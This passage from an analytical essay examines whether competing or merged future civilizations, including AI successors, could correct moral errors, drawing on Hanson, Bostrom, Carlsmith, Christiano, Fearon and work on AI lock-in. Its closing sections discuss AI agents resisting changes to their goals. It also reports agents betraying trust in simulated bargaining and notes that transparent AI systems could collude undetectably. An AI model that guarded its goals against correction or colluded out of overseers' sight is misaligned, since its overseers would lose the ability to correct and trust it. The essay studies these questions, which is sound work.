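Neither group could grow like this for long on one planet, and one of the best-known models of selection concerns expansion into space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) imagined colonists who send "seed" ships to stars and other "oases". Each seed builds up resources where it lands and then launches more seeds. Hanson assumed that the colonists' values vary or can mutate, that each colony can act on its own values, that whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it, and that the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest colonists to pull ahead. Colonists who linger to enjoy an oasis then fall behind, and eventually the frontier consists of those who do whatever keeps them at the frontier, regardless of what the first colonists wanted.

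Life at this frontier is harsh because competition for speed continues until, on average, only one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony. If a frontier seed's descendants could multiply and still keep pace, some could trade part of that growth for extra speed and become the new frontier. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry to catch up instead of building stable, long-lasting civilizations.

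Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and he did not estimate how much of the universe's resources colonists would burn. The share could be small, because extra speed soon brings little benefit. A ship travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light crosses 100 light years in about 101 years. Reaching 99.9 per cent takes about three and a half times as much kinetic energy and saves less than a year. Colonists might still burn a great deal by sending more ships or arming them. Hanson also left out agreements among colonies and did not look closely at slower waves of colonists with other values, who might live on what the first wave left unused.

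Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described how something similar could happen to a civilization that never leaves home. He imagined an economy of "uploads", computer copies of human minds. It becomes cheaper for them to buy arithmetic, language and eventually decisions about their own lives from specialised modules than to do these things themselves. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking lose ground to the rest. The result could be an enormously rich and complex society with no conscious beings in it. In a second scenario the workers stay conscious, but love, jokes, games and art give way to endless drudgery, because agents that spend time on such things produce less.

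Both scenarios rely on minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Their population can then grow faster than the economy, lowering average income until minds can barely afford to run. Bostrom thinks people have avoided this so far because their preferences have not adapted to their circumstances. For example, few men donate constantly to sperm banks, as they would if they wanted as many offspring as possible.

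Bostrom considers the hope that art or humour might survive competition as a way of showing off. Animals and people often show off with displays that take many resources and are hard to fake, such as a peacock's tail. He doubts that art or humour would survive this way, because advanced minds could let an auditor inspect them directly, which would take fewer resources. Resource-intensive displays can also be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their wealth in public.

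Bostrom does not predict either scenario. He sees no strong reason to believe or deny that consciousness and play will stop being useful enough to survive competition, and he wants to weaken the assumption that evolution will keep producing good things because it has in the past. Either scenario would be a value error that no agent had ever argued for, and the first might leave nobody who could care about it.

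He also distinguishes agents that lose everything to a competitor and die out from agents that survive with a shrinking share of the whole, as the reflective group did. He doubts that the survivors could keep their faster-growing rivals from taking what they have left.

### Races that agreement can end, and one that it cannot

In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that people often treat as one. Some races hurt everyone in them. In an arms race, every side would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else, but no side dares to stop first. Agreement can end such a race because everyone wants it to end. Other races include an agent that does not want to stop. Carlsmith's main example is the power maximiser, which wants growth and resources for their own sake.

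In a simple model, two civilizations each own half a galaxy and are racing for a second, empty one. Each decides how much of what it owns to burn in the race, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burn. If both want galaxies in order to use them, each does best to burn a quarter of a galaxy when the other does the same. That leaves each with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they agreed to burn nothing and split the new galaxy evenly, each would have one galaxy in total, so both have a reason to sign and enforce a treaty.

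Suppose one of the two civilizations is a power maximiser that cares only about taking new territory, so it burns everything it has. The other civilization's best reply is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29 per cent of the new galaxy and leaves it with 0.59 of a galaxy in total. The power maximiser wins the other 71 per cent, so it would refuse an even split. It would accept three-quarters of the new galaxy, which would leave the other civilization with 0.75 instead of 0.59. But the power maximiser would then own 1.25 galaxies and enter the next race with a large lead. Some power maximisers might also enjoy the burning itself and refuse even that offer.

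Power maximisers can arise without anyone building them on purpose. Carlsmith thinks there is a steady pressure in that direction, because an agent that begins to want growth a little more for its own sake may get a small advantage over its neighbours. In Hanson (2008), the eventual mix of goals and strategies among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

### Copying a ruthless rival

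Agents with good values might not need anyone's agreement if they could do whatever their rivals do. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world in which AI systems with bad values control 1 per cent of the resources and humans control the rest. The assumption is that for any strategy the AIs could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that gains about as much flexible influence, meaning influence that humans can decide how to use later. If so, the humans could divide into 99 groups that each do as well as the AIs, and together they would end up with 99 per cent of the future. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

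Christiano considers the assumption close enough to true to serve as a default, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The one that worries him most is that humans might be able to build powerful AI systems but not ones that share human values. Several of the others would apply among AI successors too.

- **Spending on the present.** If the AIs put everything they have into gaining future influence and the humans put in only a tenth, the AIs could end up with nearly 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1.
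- **Threats.** A small group that does not mind destroying the world can demand an equal share as its price for not doing so. The majority cannot copy this, because it does mind.
- **Persuasion.** Simple ideals, such as making the universe as complex as possible, may be easier to spread than subtle ones.
- **Fragility.** An agent that has to protect vulnerable beings gives its enemies something to attack.

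Carlsmith adds that agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal, and that agents that reflect less may have an advantage even if they are making mistakes by their own standards. He imagines an agent whose strategy causes a great deal of suffering. The agent would be horrified if it thought about this, so it competes better by never doing so. The same could happen to the civilization that neglects its small minds. On the reflective reading of error, the agent's indifference is clearly a mistake, since the agent would give it up if it understood more. But agents that do come to understand more give up a practice that helps them compete, and their share of the civilization falls. Selection then works against noticing the error, which is the first step in correcting it.

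Agents can also gain by caring less about what their successors value. An agent that wants its values to last has to spend time and resources checking each new copy or colony before releasing it, while an agent that is content for any successor to flourish can expand without checking. This competition would make lock-in less likely, because values would keep drifting and new ones would keep appearing. But the new values would spread or disappear according to how fast their holders grew, so the changes would not count as corrections under the minimal definition, which requires change to come from reasons that others can examine.

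Christiano points out that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. The reflective group could have done so at any time in the first few hundred periods, but by the end it was too small.

### Expanding now and spending later

The most direct reply to Hanson is that patient agents can behave like ruthless ones until the race is over. Assadi's paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* traces this argument to a 2012 blog post by Carl Shulman. Shulman imagined one civilization that wants to fill the stars with happy lives and another that only wants to expand. The first could expand as fast as the second until no unclaimed galaxies remained within reach, and only then use its resources to create happy lives. Its ships would need a few extra instructions, which would add almost nothing to the huge amount of data any such ship must carry. Shulman suggested that this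 might slow the ships by one part in a trillion, leaving them a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. If the reflective group's growth rate had been only one part in a trillion below its rival's 3 per cent, its odds would have taken about 330 trillion periods to shift as far as they did in 1,000.

Shulman gave two further reasons to think that selection would have little time or variation to act on. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race will end. Machines could also preserve their values far more exactly than animals preserve their genes, because computers can compare copies of their data and repair any differences. Such accurate copying undermines Hanson's assumption that values will vary, at least for colonists from a single source.

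Exact copying also preserves mistakes. A civilization that fixed its values before setting out, to protect them from competition, would carry its indifference to the small minds to every galaxy it reached. Shulman's proposal partly addresses this, since the ships could carry an instruction to obey orders sent after them. The civilization could then go on reflecting at home while its ships expanded at full speed. The small minds aboard would have to wait for the orders, possibly for billions of years, and the ships would need a way to tell a genuine correction from a rival's forgery. Whoever had the authority to send the orders would also have great power over everything the ships had reached.

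The strategy requires a civilization to hold back from spending for a very long time. Humans find this hard, though a designer could build in the patience. It also works only against rivals whose methods a decent agent is willing to copy. If the fastest way to expand is to run billions of suffering minds, the patient civilization has to fall behind or do the same.

### What competition might preserve

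Competition may destroy less than Bostrom feared. Groups whose members cooperate tend to defeat groups whose members fight among themselves, and this is probably one reason that humans evolved kindness, loyalty and a sense of fairness. Competition can also preserve variety. When one species becomes very common, other species gain by specialising against it. Thousands of kinds of plankton live in the oceans despite intense competition.

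Carlsmith grants some of this. Power maximisers would need minds to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep learning. Nobody understands consciousness well, and it may come with any mind sophisticated enough to model itself and the world. In that case, even a world of power maximisers would contain a great deal of conscious experience. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and notes that agents who cooperate with useful partners need not be nice to the weak.

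An agent gains by cooperating with those who can return a favour or take revenge, and the small minds can do neither. If distress made them worse at their work, competition would push their owners to relieve it, but only as far as the work improved. Artificial agents may also be clever enough to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them. They would then have less use for the general habit of decency that makes some humans care about creatures that can do nothing for them.

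Another hope is that defence will be easy in space. If the owner of a star system could hold off attackers using few resources, it could leave the race and spend the rest on whatever it values. The distances between stars favour the defender, since attackers would take a long time to arrive and sending a large force would use a lot of resources. But Carlsmith is wary of people who are confident about this, and a civilization's largest structures might be easy targets. Easy defence would also protect only what somebody already owns, so the race for unclaimed stars would go on.

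### Three ways to avoid a future that nobody chose

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they usually won fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they displaced. Stone Age people could not have voted on the change because they had no way to coordinate across the world.

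Assadi thinks competition may turn out to be stronger than modern life makes it look. Wealth has grown faster than population for two centuries, which leaves people free to do unprofitable things. Technology also changes so quickly that the practices best suited to one period have no time to spread everywhere before the next begins. If growth and invention eventually slow, selection will have more time to work.

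He identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Strong coordination among many actors could do the same without a government. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and assigned them by lot. Each fisher moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. A strong advantage for defenders would let each group ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea.

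Assadi argues that it is hard to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future without at least one of these conditions. If so, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have also failed. Someone who puts the three probabilities at 60, 50 and 50 per cent has to accept at least a 15 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. To get the minimum below 1 per cent, they could lower all three to 20 per cent, which makes 0.8 per cent. Assadi gives no estimates of his own. He wants to show that a person needs several confident beliefs about the far future in order to dismiss the possibility. The result is only a minimum because a world government might exist and still let the competition run. It also sets aside the chance that humanity dies out or loses control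 to AI systems first.

Better technology could make coordination easier, for example if rivals jointly built machines to enforce their treaties. But each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote nuclear inspection software that looked trustworthy but would secretly accept fake warheads. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

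These conditions affect the third step of correction, in which those with power change course. Suppose every power in a plural order became convinced that the small minds' suffering matters, but any power that stopped using them would fall behind and lose its territory. Without coordination or safe borders, the powers would keep using the small minds despite their agreement.

### The dangers of restraint

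If agreement cannot stop power maximisers, someone has to prevent them from arising or growing strong. Carlsmith says this could involve measures such as bans on creating agents with these values and limits on reproduction, settlement in space and military power. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children after hearing a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

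People who call for more control tend to picture the best version of it, but Carlsmith warns that they may get a worse one. The worst case is a totalitarian state, and he also fears a stagnant, incompetent and uniform world, run by something like a guild that keeps newcomers out and no longer explores or learns. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable because, with no rivals to fall behind, it could stay in power by following a simple rule, "Avoid all change." Such a state would be very bad at correcting errors, because it would resist any change, including a proposal to protect the small minds.

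Restraining competition for long may not be possible. The enforcer would have to foresee new kinds of competitor and keep its own officials and parts from competing with one another, without stopping them from learning. Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint, at least on power maximisers. He thinks a world of unlimited competition might turn out tolerable, but is too likely to be terrible to simply allow. He is judging which danger is greater, and has no model or historical record that could settle the question.

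Restraint can also be milder than a ban. The reflective group lost its majority because the other group grew one percentage point faster, so a levy that cut the other group's growth by one point would have kept the shares at 99 to 1 indefinitely. Nobody would have needed to judge anyone's motives, and the other group could have kept its values and argued for them. But some authority would have had to collect the levy from every group, including those that had already left for other stars.

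## Whether a divided world or a single ruler would last

An arrangement can correct errors only while it exists. A levy on fast-growing powers, for example, works only while somebody can collect it. A divided world could end in a war that leaves one winner, or its powers could agree to merge. A single ruler could lose control to rebels or split into factions.

### Why powers fight when a bargain would be better

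War destroys things that both sides want, so rational enemies should prefer a settlement that gives each at least what it could expect from fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them from finding one. The usual answer was that no world government exists to prevent wars, but he pointed out that this explains why states can fight, not why they would choose to.

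Suppose the scholar and the healer both claim a star system full of small minds. The scholar would win a war with a probability of 60 per cent. If the whole system is worth 1, fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the scholar and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the healer, so both do better with any division that gives the scholar between 0.5 and 0.7. If side A wins with probability p and the two sides' costs are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, this bargaining range runs from

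p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>.

Fearon measures the costs of fighting relative to the value of the prize, so the same damage counts as a smaller cost to an agent that cares more about the outcome. If both sides cared twice as much about the star system, each cost would shrink to 0.05 and the range would narrow to between 0.55 and 0.65. Powers that disagree about final values may therefore have less room to settle than powers with a minor quarrel. The range also depends on neither side liking gambling or enjoying fighting for its own sake, as some power maximisers might.

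Rational powers can fail to agree on a deal within the range if one of them knows something the other does not. Suppose the healer has a secret weapon that cuts the scholar's real chance of victory to 30 per cent. The healer will now let the scholar have at most 0.4, but the scholar, unaware of the weapon, still insists on at least 0.5. Announcing the weapon would not help, because a healer without one would make the same announcement, and proving it exists might show the scholar how to destroy it. Japan was in this position before its war with Russia in 1904. Its chief of staff put the chances at even, while Russia's leaders felt almost sure of winning and had no reason to believe Japanese boasts. Japan could not explain its plan of attack without spoiling it.

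Powers can also fail to settle because neither can trust the other's promises. Suppose a territory yields 1 unit a year for ten years. In a war, each side would lose half a unit and the winner would take the whole yield from then on. The scholar would have a 30 per cent chance of winning this year, but an 80 per cent chance from next year. If the healer attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.5 units. If it waits, it can get at most 1 unit this year, and after that the scholar will offer it only what it could then expect from a war, 0.2 × 9 − 0.5 = 1.3, for a total of 2.3. Both would prefer a deal in which the healer keeps 7 of the 10 units, since the scholar can expect only 2.5 from a war now. But nothing would hold the scholar to the deal next year, so the healer attacks. It does so even if it has no fear of a later attack, because the peace terms it would have to accept later are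 worse for it than war now.

An advantage in striking first has a similar effect. In the star system, suppose the scholar would win 75 per cent of the time if it attacked by surprise and 45 per cent of the time if the healer struck first. The scholar then needs a share of at least 0.65 to keep the peace, but the healer will concede at most 0.55. Both would still prefer any division that gives the scholar between 0.5 and 0.7 to an open war, but under every such division at least one of them would gain by attacking by surprise.

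In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces some wars to large, rapid shifts in power, which AI successors might produce whenever one of them redesigned itself. He also argues that deterrence can use up more resources than a war would. Suppose two equal powers each produce 100 units a year and spend 20 of them deterring the other. If a war destroyed a tenth of all production, the winner would have 180 units a year and nobody to deter. An even chance of winning is therefore worth 90 units a year on average, more than the 80 each power has left after deterrence. Both would rather disarm and keep 100, but neither trusts the other to do it. Powers that never died would have to keep spending on deterrence forever.

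Some prizes seem impossible to split, such as the Spanish throne, the dispute over which set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since rulers can compensate the loser or draw lots, as Mafia bosses reportedly did with construction contracts. A draw that gave the scholar a 60 per cent chance of the whole star system would leave each side 0.1 better off than a war. But if the scholar lost the draw, it would do better to fight, so Powell concludes that the real obstacle is again that nobody can enforce the promise to accept the result. Moral disputes may be easier to compromise on than they look, since the scholar and the healer could bargain over the number of small minds in the experiments, the hours or the severity.

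### What inspection could change

AIs that can examine one another's code and weapons may still keep secrets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that, as AI systems become more capable, their reasons for keeping secrets will limit the exchange of information more than technical barriers do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that AI agents have bargained in bad faith in simulated trading, and describes agents that build up trust and then betray it when the stakes are highest.

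Inspection carries its own risk, because a power that reveals a secret to reach a deal can't be sure the other side won't exploit it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes this problem as especially acute among AI agents, which can process and exploit information on a large scale. Two powers might avoid it by jointly building a machine that examines both arsenals, announces the odds and then erases itself. They would need to trust the machine, which could be hard, as the contest entries that secretly accepted fake warheads suggest.

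Inspection may do more to make promises credible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play once and cannot observe each other, rational players defect. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) explains how two computer programs can avoid this outcome if each can read the other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a formal system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, even though it might seem that each would wait forever for the other.

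The logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can prove the statement itself. This applies to the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If the statement had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and they do. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that the system proves only true things about the programs.

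Partial knowledge also helps. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain. Promises of this kind would prevent the healer's attack in the ten-year example if the scholar could rewrite itself now so that it would still hand over the 7 units later.

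The theorem applies to the code that actually runs, but a power could show one program while running another, or hide an army elsewhere. Agents that trust each other can also cooperate against outsiders. Levine warns that mutually transparent AI systems could collude in ways humans could neither match nor detect.

### When agreement becomes merger

If AI powers can make promises this reliable, they may have little reason to stay separate. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts, while companies that merge have to keep managing employees with aims of their own. Two AI systems could avoid both problems by building a third that maximises a weighted average of their goals and transferring everything they own to it. They would need to check it only once, while building it,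 which should be easier than verifying what an existing rival is running. Dai concluded that a society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

Suppose the scholar and the healer merge and give their goals weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Each scores every policy from 0 to 1. The scholar gives ordinary experiments on the small minds 1 and a ban 0, and the healer does the reverse. Painless experiments get 0.8 from the scholar and 0.9 from the healer. The weighted averages are 0.6 for ordinary experiments, 0.4 for a ban and 0.84 for painless experiments, so the merged agent chooses the painless ones. The small minds' protection no longer depends on whether the healer can keep paying for it.

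But if painless experiments gave poor data and the scholar scored them at only 0.3, their average score would fall to 0.54, and the merged agent would run ordinary experiments everywhere. If the two had stayed separate and divided the star system, the healer could have protected the minds in its own part. A careful healer would therefore insist on a rule that protected a fixed share of the minds regardless of the averages.

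A healer bound by a treaty can keep looking for evidence and arguing for better terms, but after a merger no separate healer remains to object. The merged agent can still learn facts, and would act if it discovered that an experiment hurt more than it had thought. But it has no reason to regard the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 as a mistake, although the two sides' bargaining strength set them, regardless of which side was right. If neither side had cared about the small minds, the merged agent would give their suffering zero weight from then on.

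Merger may not go that far. Dai noted that minds which change their own goals to match might need a trusted third party to confirm the change, and none remains when only two blocs are left. Averaging goals also requires a designer to be able to separate them from the rest of a mind, but an AI system might store its values in many habits and intuitions, as humans seem to. Powers could also merge only their armed forces and keep their thinkers separate. But Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that the ability to coordinate easily is a competitive advantage, which could push them to merge further. Laws help people with different aims go on disagreeing, but the post argues that AI systems with merged goals would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

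### Why a singleton might last

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is probably true, partly because of a long trend towards larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations. New technology might also help, through better surveillance and lie detection, or by giving one group a decisive lead in AI. A disaster could build support for central control, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. But large units also break up, which weakens the trend as evidence. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires dissolved. Bostrom also mentions that cryptography could make some kinds of central control harder.

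He also thinks that a singleton might be stable for ever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the fullest argument for this in *AGI and Lock-in*, which examines what brought down past regimes and whether AGI could remove each cause.

- **Invasion.** Foreign armies ended Hitler's planned thousand-year empire after twelve years. A world state has no foreigners.
- **Death.** New leaders bring new views, but AI systems do not age, and stored copies would protect them from accidents and assassins.
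- **Technical and social change.** Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Such shifts would end once a civilization had invented everything important, and a dominant ruler could probably survive them before then.
- **Revolt.** Rebels usually need soldiers who join them or stand aside. AI soldiers that shared the ruler's goals would do neither.

Death may matter less than the other three causes. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators did not age. A ruler that removed all four causes would also lose several ways human states have dropped bad policies, such as the death of a leader and the arrival of new ideas.

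A lasting regime must also keep its goals the same. Laws and scriptures leave out most of what their writers thought, but a civilization could store whole minds and ask them about new cases. Digital copying can be almost perfect. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every digit, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being changed by a fault between checks. If each check restores the majority value, an error survives only when at least two copies change between the same two checks, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance is about one in a hundred quadrillion. This assumes that faults are independent, as Condorcet's theorem assumes of votes, so the copies should be kept in different places.

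Perfect storage does not stop a mind from changing as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could keep resetting its AI systems to an earlier state, and have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned more. For a hard decision, it could start up several copies of the original mind, tell each the facts in a different order and compare their answers. The regime could forbid any argument that still unsettled them. Finnveden and colleagues also point out that even an incoherent set of values could last if the regime stopped progress in philosophy.

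These methods would preserve mistakes too, as exact copying would on Shulman's ships. Suppose the founding mind gave no weight to the small minds' suffering, and a researcher that had studied those minds for years began to care about it. Its supervisor would compare it with the original, find a difference, and reset it, treating the first step of correction as a malfunction. On the reflective reading of error, a regime that banned philosophy could be wrong by its own standards and never find out. The same methods could instead protect a few approved routes to change, such as voting or moral reflection, and the three authors think that kind of stability might be good.

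They argue only that such a regime is feasible, not that it is likely. They are most confident that one could last millions of years on Earth, which it could manage by letting everything stagnate. They think it more likely than not that a society could last trillions of years, unless it meets aliens. Their case is weakest where it depends on people first learning to give AI systems the goals they intend. They admit they cannot rule out every source of drift after that.

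### Whether one agent could hold together

In a Palladium essay attacking the idea of a singleton, Wolf Tivy says he thinks no mind or state stays unified for long. People and countries unite against outside resistance and split into factions without it. A singleton has no rival, so its armies, industries and cities would compete with one another even if they agreed about ultimate values. Reasoning alone also could not settle some disagreements. To learn whether an industrial or a biological technology works better, a ruler might have to build both, and each would then have supporters and need resources.

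Tivy's argument describes human states well. Officials want promotion for themselves, as did the provincial leaders who exaggerated China's harvests. Copies of an agent that wants only a certain state of the world have no such private interest, so one copy has no reason to mind if another gets the job. Finnveden and colleagues accept that copies of a human mind could come into conflict, because each would want its own happiness. So the argument is strong against a singleton made from human-like minds and weaker against one whose designers had removed selfish goals. Even loyal copies could drift apart in distant star systems, where they would learn different things and messages would take years. A singleton can also survive a good deal of factional conflict, as long as no faction can overthrow it.

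Tivy's second argument is that values depend on a picture of the world, and successful rulers change the world. He thinks liberty was a clear idea in eighteenth-century America and has become ambiguous since. A singleton founded to protect "persons" would have to decide whether each new kind of small mind counted as a person. Its founders' instructions might not settle the question, even if they were copied perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this problem too. A regime could avoid the problem by forbidding new kinds of mind and new ideas, and with no rivals it might survive the stagnation. A regime that kept learning would be less sure of keeping its values, but it would have more chances to notice that some of them were wrong.

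Tivy's last argument comes from mathematics. Suppose an agent wants to hand control to an improved version of itself that acts on whatever it can prove. The agent wants a guarantee that everything its successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, that system would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove "if this has a proof, then it is true" about every statement could prove every statement, including false ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also describes the opposite failure, in which agents that trust their future selves without any reason may put off a task forever because they can always do it later. Tivy concludes that stable rational agency may be impossible, and he notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up after looking for such designs for twenty years.

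The limits are real but narrower than he suggests. He writes that attempts to build programs which prove each other's cooperation run into these theorems immediately, yet FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify switching on the next, and no agent's power of proof falls below a set level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and offers two logics that stay consistent.

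The obstacle also applies to agents that need proofs, but an agent that reasons in probabilities may avoid it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch proofs that certain agents of this kind would never prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not how it thinks. One also assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other, which the three regard as close to assuming the conclusion. These proofs do not show that a real AI system would keep its values.

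However, a singleton needs only a low enough failure rate, not a proof. If each handover to a new version carried a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its values, and the errors accumulated, the values would survive a million handovers about 37 per cent of the time. Checking each version against the original would improve those odds.

If a singleton broke up, critics it had silenced might find protectors, but the break-up itself would not favour the ones who were right. Tivy expects wars between factions to destroy any value that does not help to win them. He can accept this because he thinks the process that selects the winners may itself be good, which he calls a leap of faith.

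How often such changes happen also matters. Suppose a divided world has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of coming under a single ruler, through war or merger, and a world under a single ruler has a 0.01 per cent chance each year of breaking up. Divided periods would then last 1,000 years on average and periods of single rule 10,000, so the civilization would spend about 91 per cent of its time under a single ruler.

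## How a single agent could find and repair its own errors

If single rulers outlast divided worlds, then for most of a civilization's history its values will depend on whether one agent can correct itself. Such an agent would have some advantages that no human state has had. The reflective group in the growth example lost its majority to a faster rival, but a single ruler could examine its values for a million years without losing anything to a competitor.

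A singleton could also adopt a correction everywhere with one decision. If it could design minds and wanted critics, it could build them rather than wait for dissenters like the Quakers to appear, as human societies have had to do.

### Why a ruler must doubt its values before it examines them

Suppose a ruler is choosing between "indifference", which gives the small minds' suffering no weight, and "concern", which gives it as much weight as anyone's. One of these values is right, and a future governed by it scores 1, while a future governed by the wrong one scores 0. A ruler that thinks the two are equally likely to be right expects a score of 0.5 if it picks one and acts now. If it reflects first, it has a 90 per cent chance of finding the right value, but the time and resources it uses lower the score by 0.05. Its expected score is then 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the ruler reflects.

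A ruler that is certain of indifference expects 1 from acting now. Reflecting first would reduce that by 0.05. If the ruler then adopted whatever it concluded, it would expect only 0.85, because it believes there is a 10 per cent chance that reflection would lead it to abandon the truth. If it ignored any surprising conclusion, it would expect 0.95, but the reflection would change nothing. So it refuses to reflect, although it may be exactly as intelligent and well informed as the ruler that reflects.

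Let p be the ruler's confidence in the value it favours, q the reliability of its reflection and c the cost. The ruler reflects only if

p < q − c.

With these numbers, a ruler stops reflecting once it is 85 per cent confident. A ruler without rivals loses less by delaying, which lowers c, but even if c were zero the limit would rise only to 90 per cent. If a ruler that is 95 per cent confident of indifference reflects and arrives at concern, it will think an error in its reflection (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095) about twice as likely as a mistake in its original view (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045). It would carry on as before, so the reflection is worthless to it. Bostrom gives the general rule that information has no value to an agent that knows the information will not affect any of its decisions, unless the agent wants knowledge for its own sake.

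Unlimited time helps a confident ruler correct its errors only if it makes the ruler's reflection more reliable. Repeating the reflection would help if the mistakes in each attempt were unrelated, but the same mind is likely to make the same mistake each time.

A ruler with little doubt about its values can still avoid a serious error if the stakes are high enough. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends weighing each moral view by how likely it is to be true and by how much is at stake on that view. Suppose that neglecting the small minds if they matter would be 100 times as bad as protecting them if they do not. A ruler that gives a 5 per cent chance to their mattering then expects a loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 from neglect and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from protection, so it protects them at once. But if it gives their mattering no chance at all, no stakes are high enough to change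 its choice.

The example also assumes that the ruler wants whichever value is right. An agent like the scholar, which simply wants knowledge, has no reason to ask whether knowledge is best, so it acts like the ruler who is certain.

### Why agents protect their goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that almost all self-improving systems would resist changes to their "utility functions", the formulas that score outcomes by how much the system wants them. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. By its original goals, this change is about the worst thing that could happen to it, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent it.

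Bostrom uses "goal-content integrity" for an agent's reason to keep its final goals from changing. It applies only to final goals, since any sensible agent changes its plans when it learns something new. He considers it in one sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to keep running, as long as some copy still has its goals.

A ruler that gives the small minds no weight can foresee that, if it became kinder, it would use resources to make them comfortable. That would be a waste by its present goals, so it has the same reason to guard against a good argument for kindness as against any other threat to those goals.

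Omohundro and Bostrom describe exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their goals, but most of them involve other agents. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or a desire for revenge so that others will not attack it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a very poor agent might accept payment to change its goals, and that a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. A singleton would not face these pressures because it has no other agents to trade with, take payment from or lose to.

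Two of Bostrom's exceptions remain. An agent may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, and would then welcome the change. It may also delete part of its goals if that part seems unlikely to matter enough to justify the resources needed to store it. This second exception could create an error if, for example, a ruler whose makers told it to protect every kind of mind deleted the instructions about kinds that did not exist yet, then built small minds of a new kind a century later with no instructions to protect them.

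A ruler's drive to preserve its goals can also keep it open to correction. A ruler that wanted whatever careful reflection would show to be best would protect its ability to reflect as firmly as the book lover protects its love of books. Bostrom observes that people want their beliefs about their own values to change as they learn more about themselves, and suggests that they often let their values drift because they do not know exactly what those values are. A ruler that began with similar uncertainty could treat criticism as information about what it wants.

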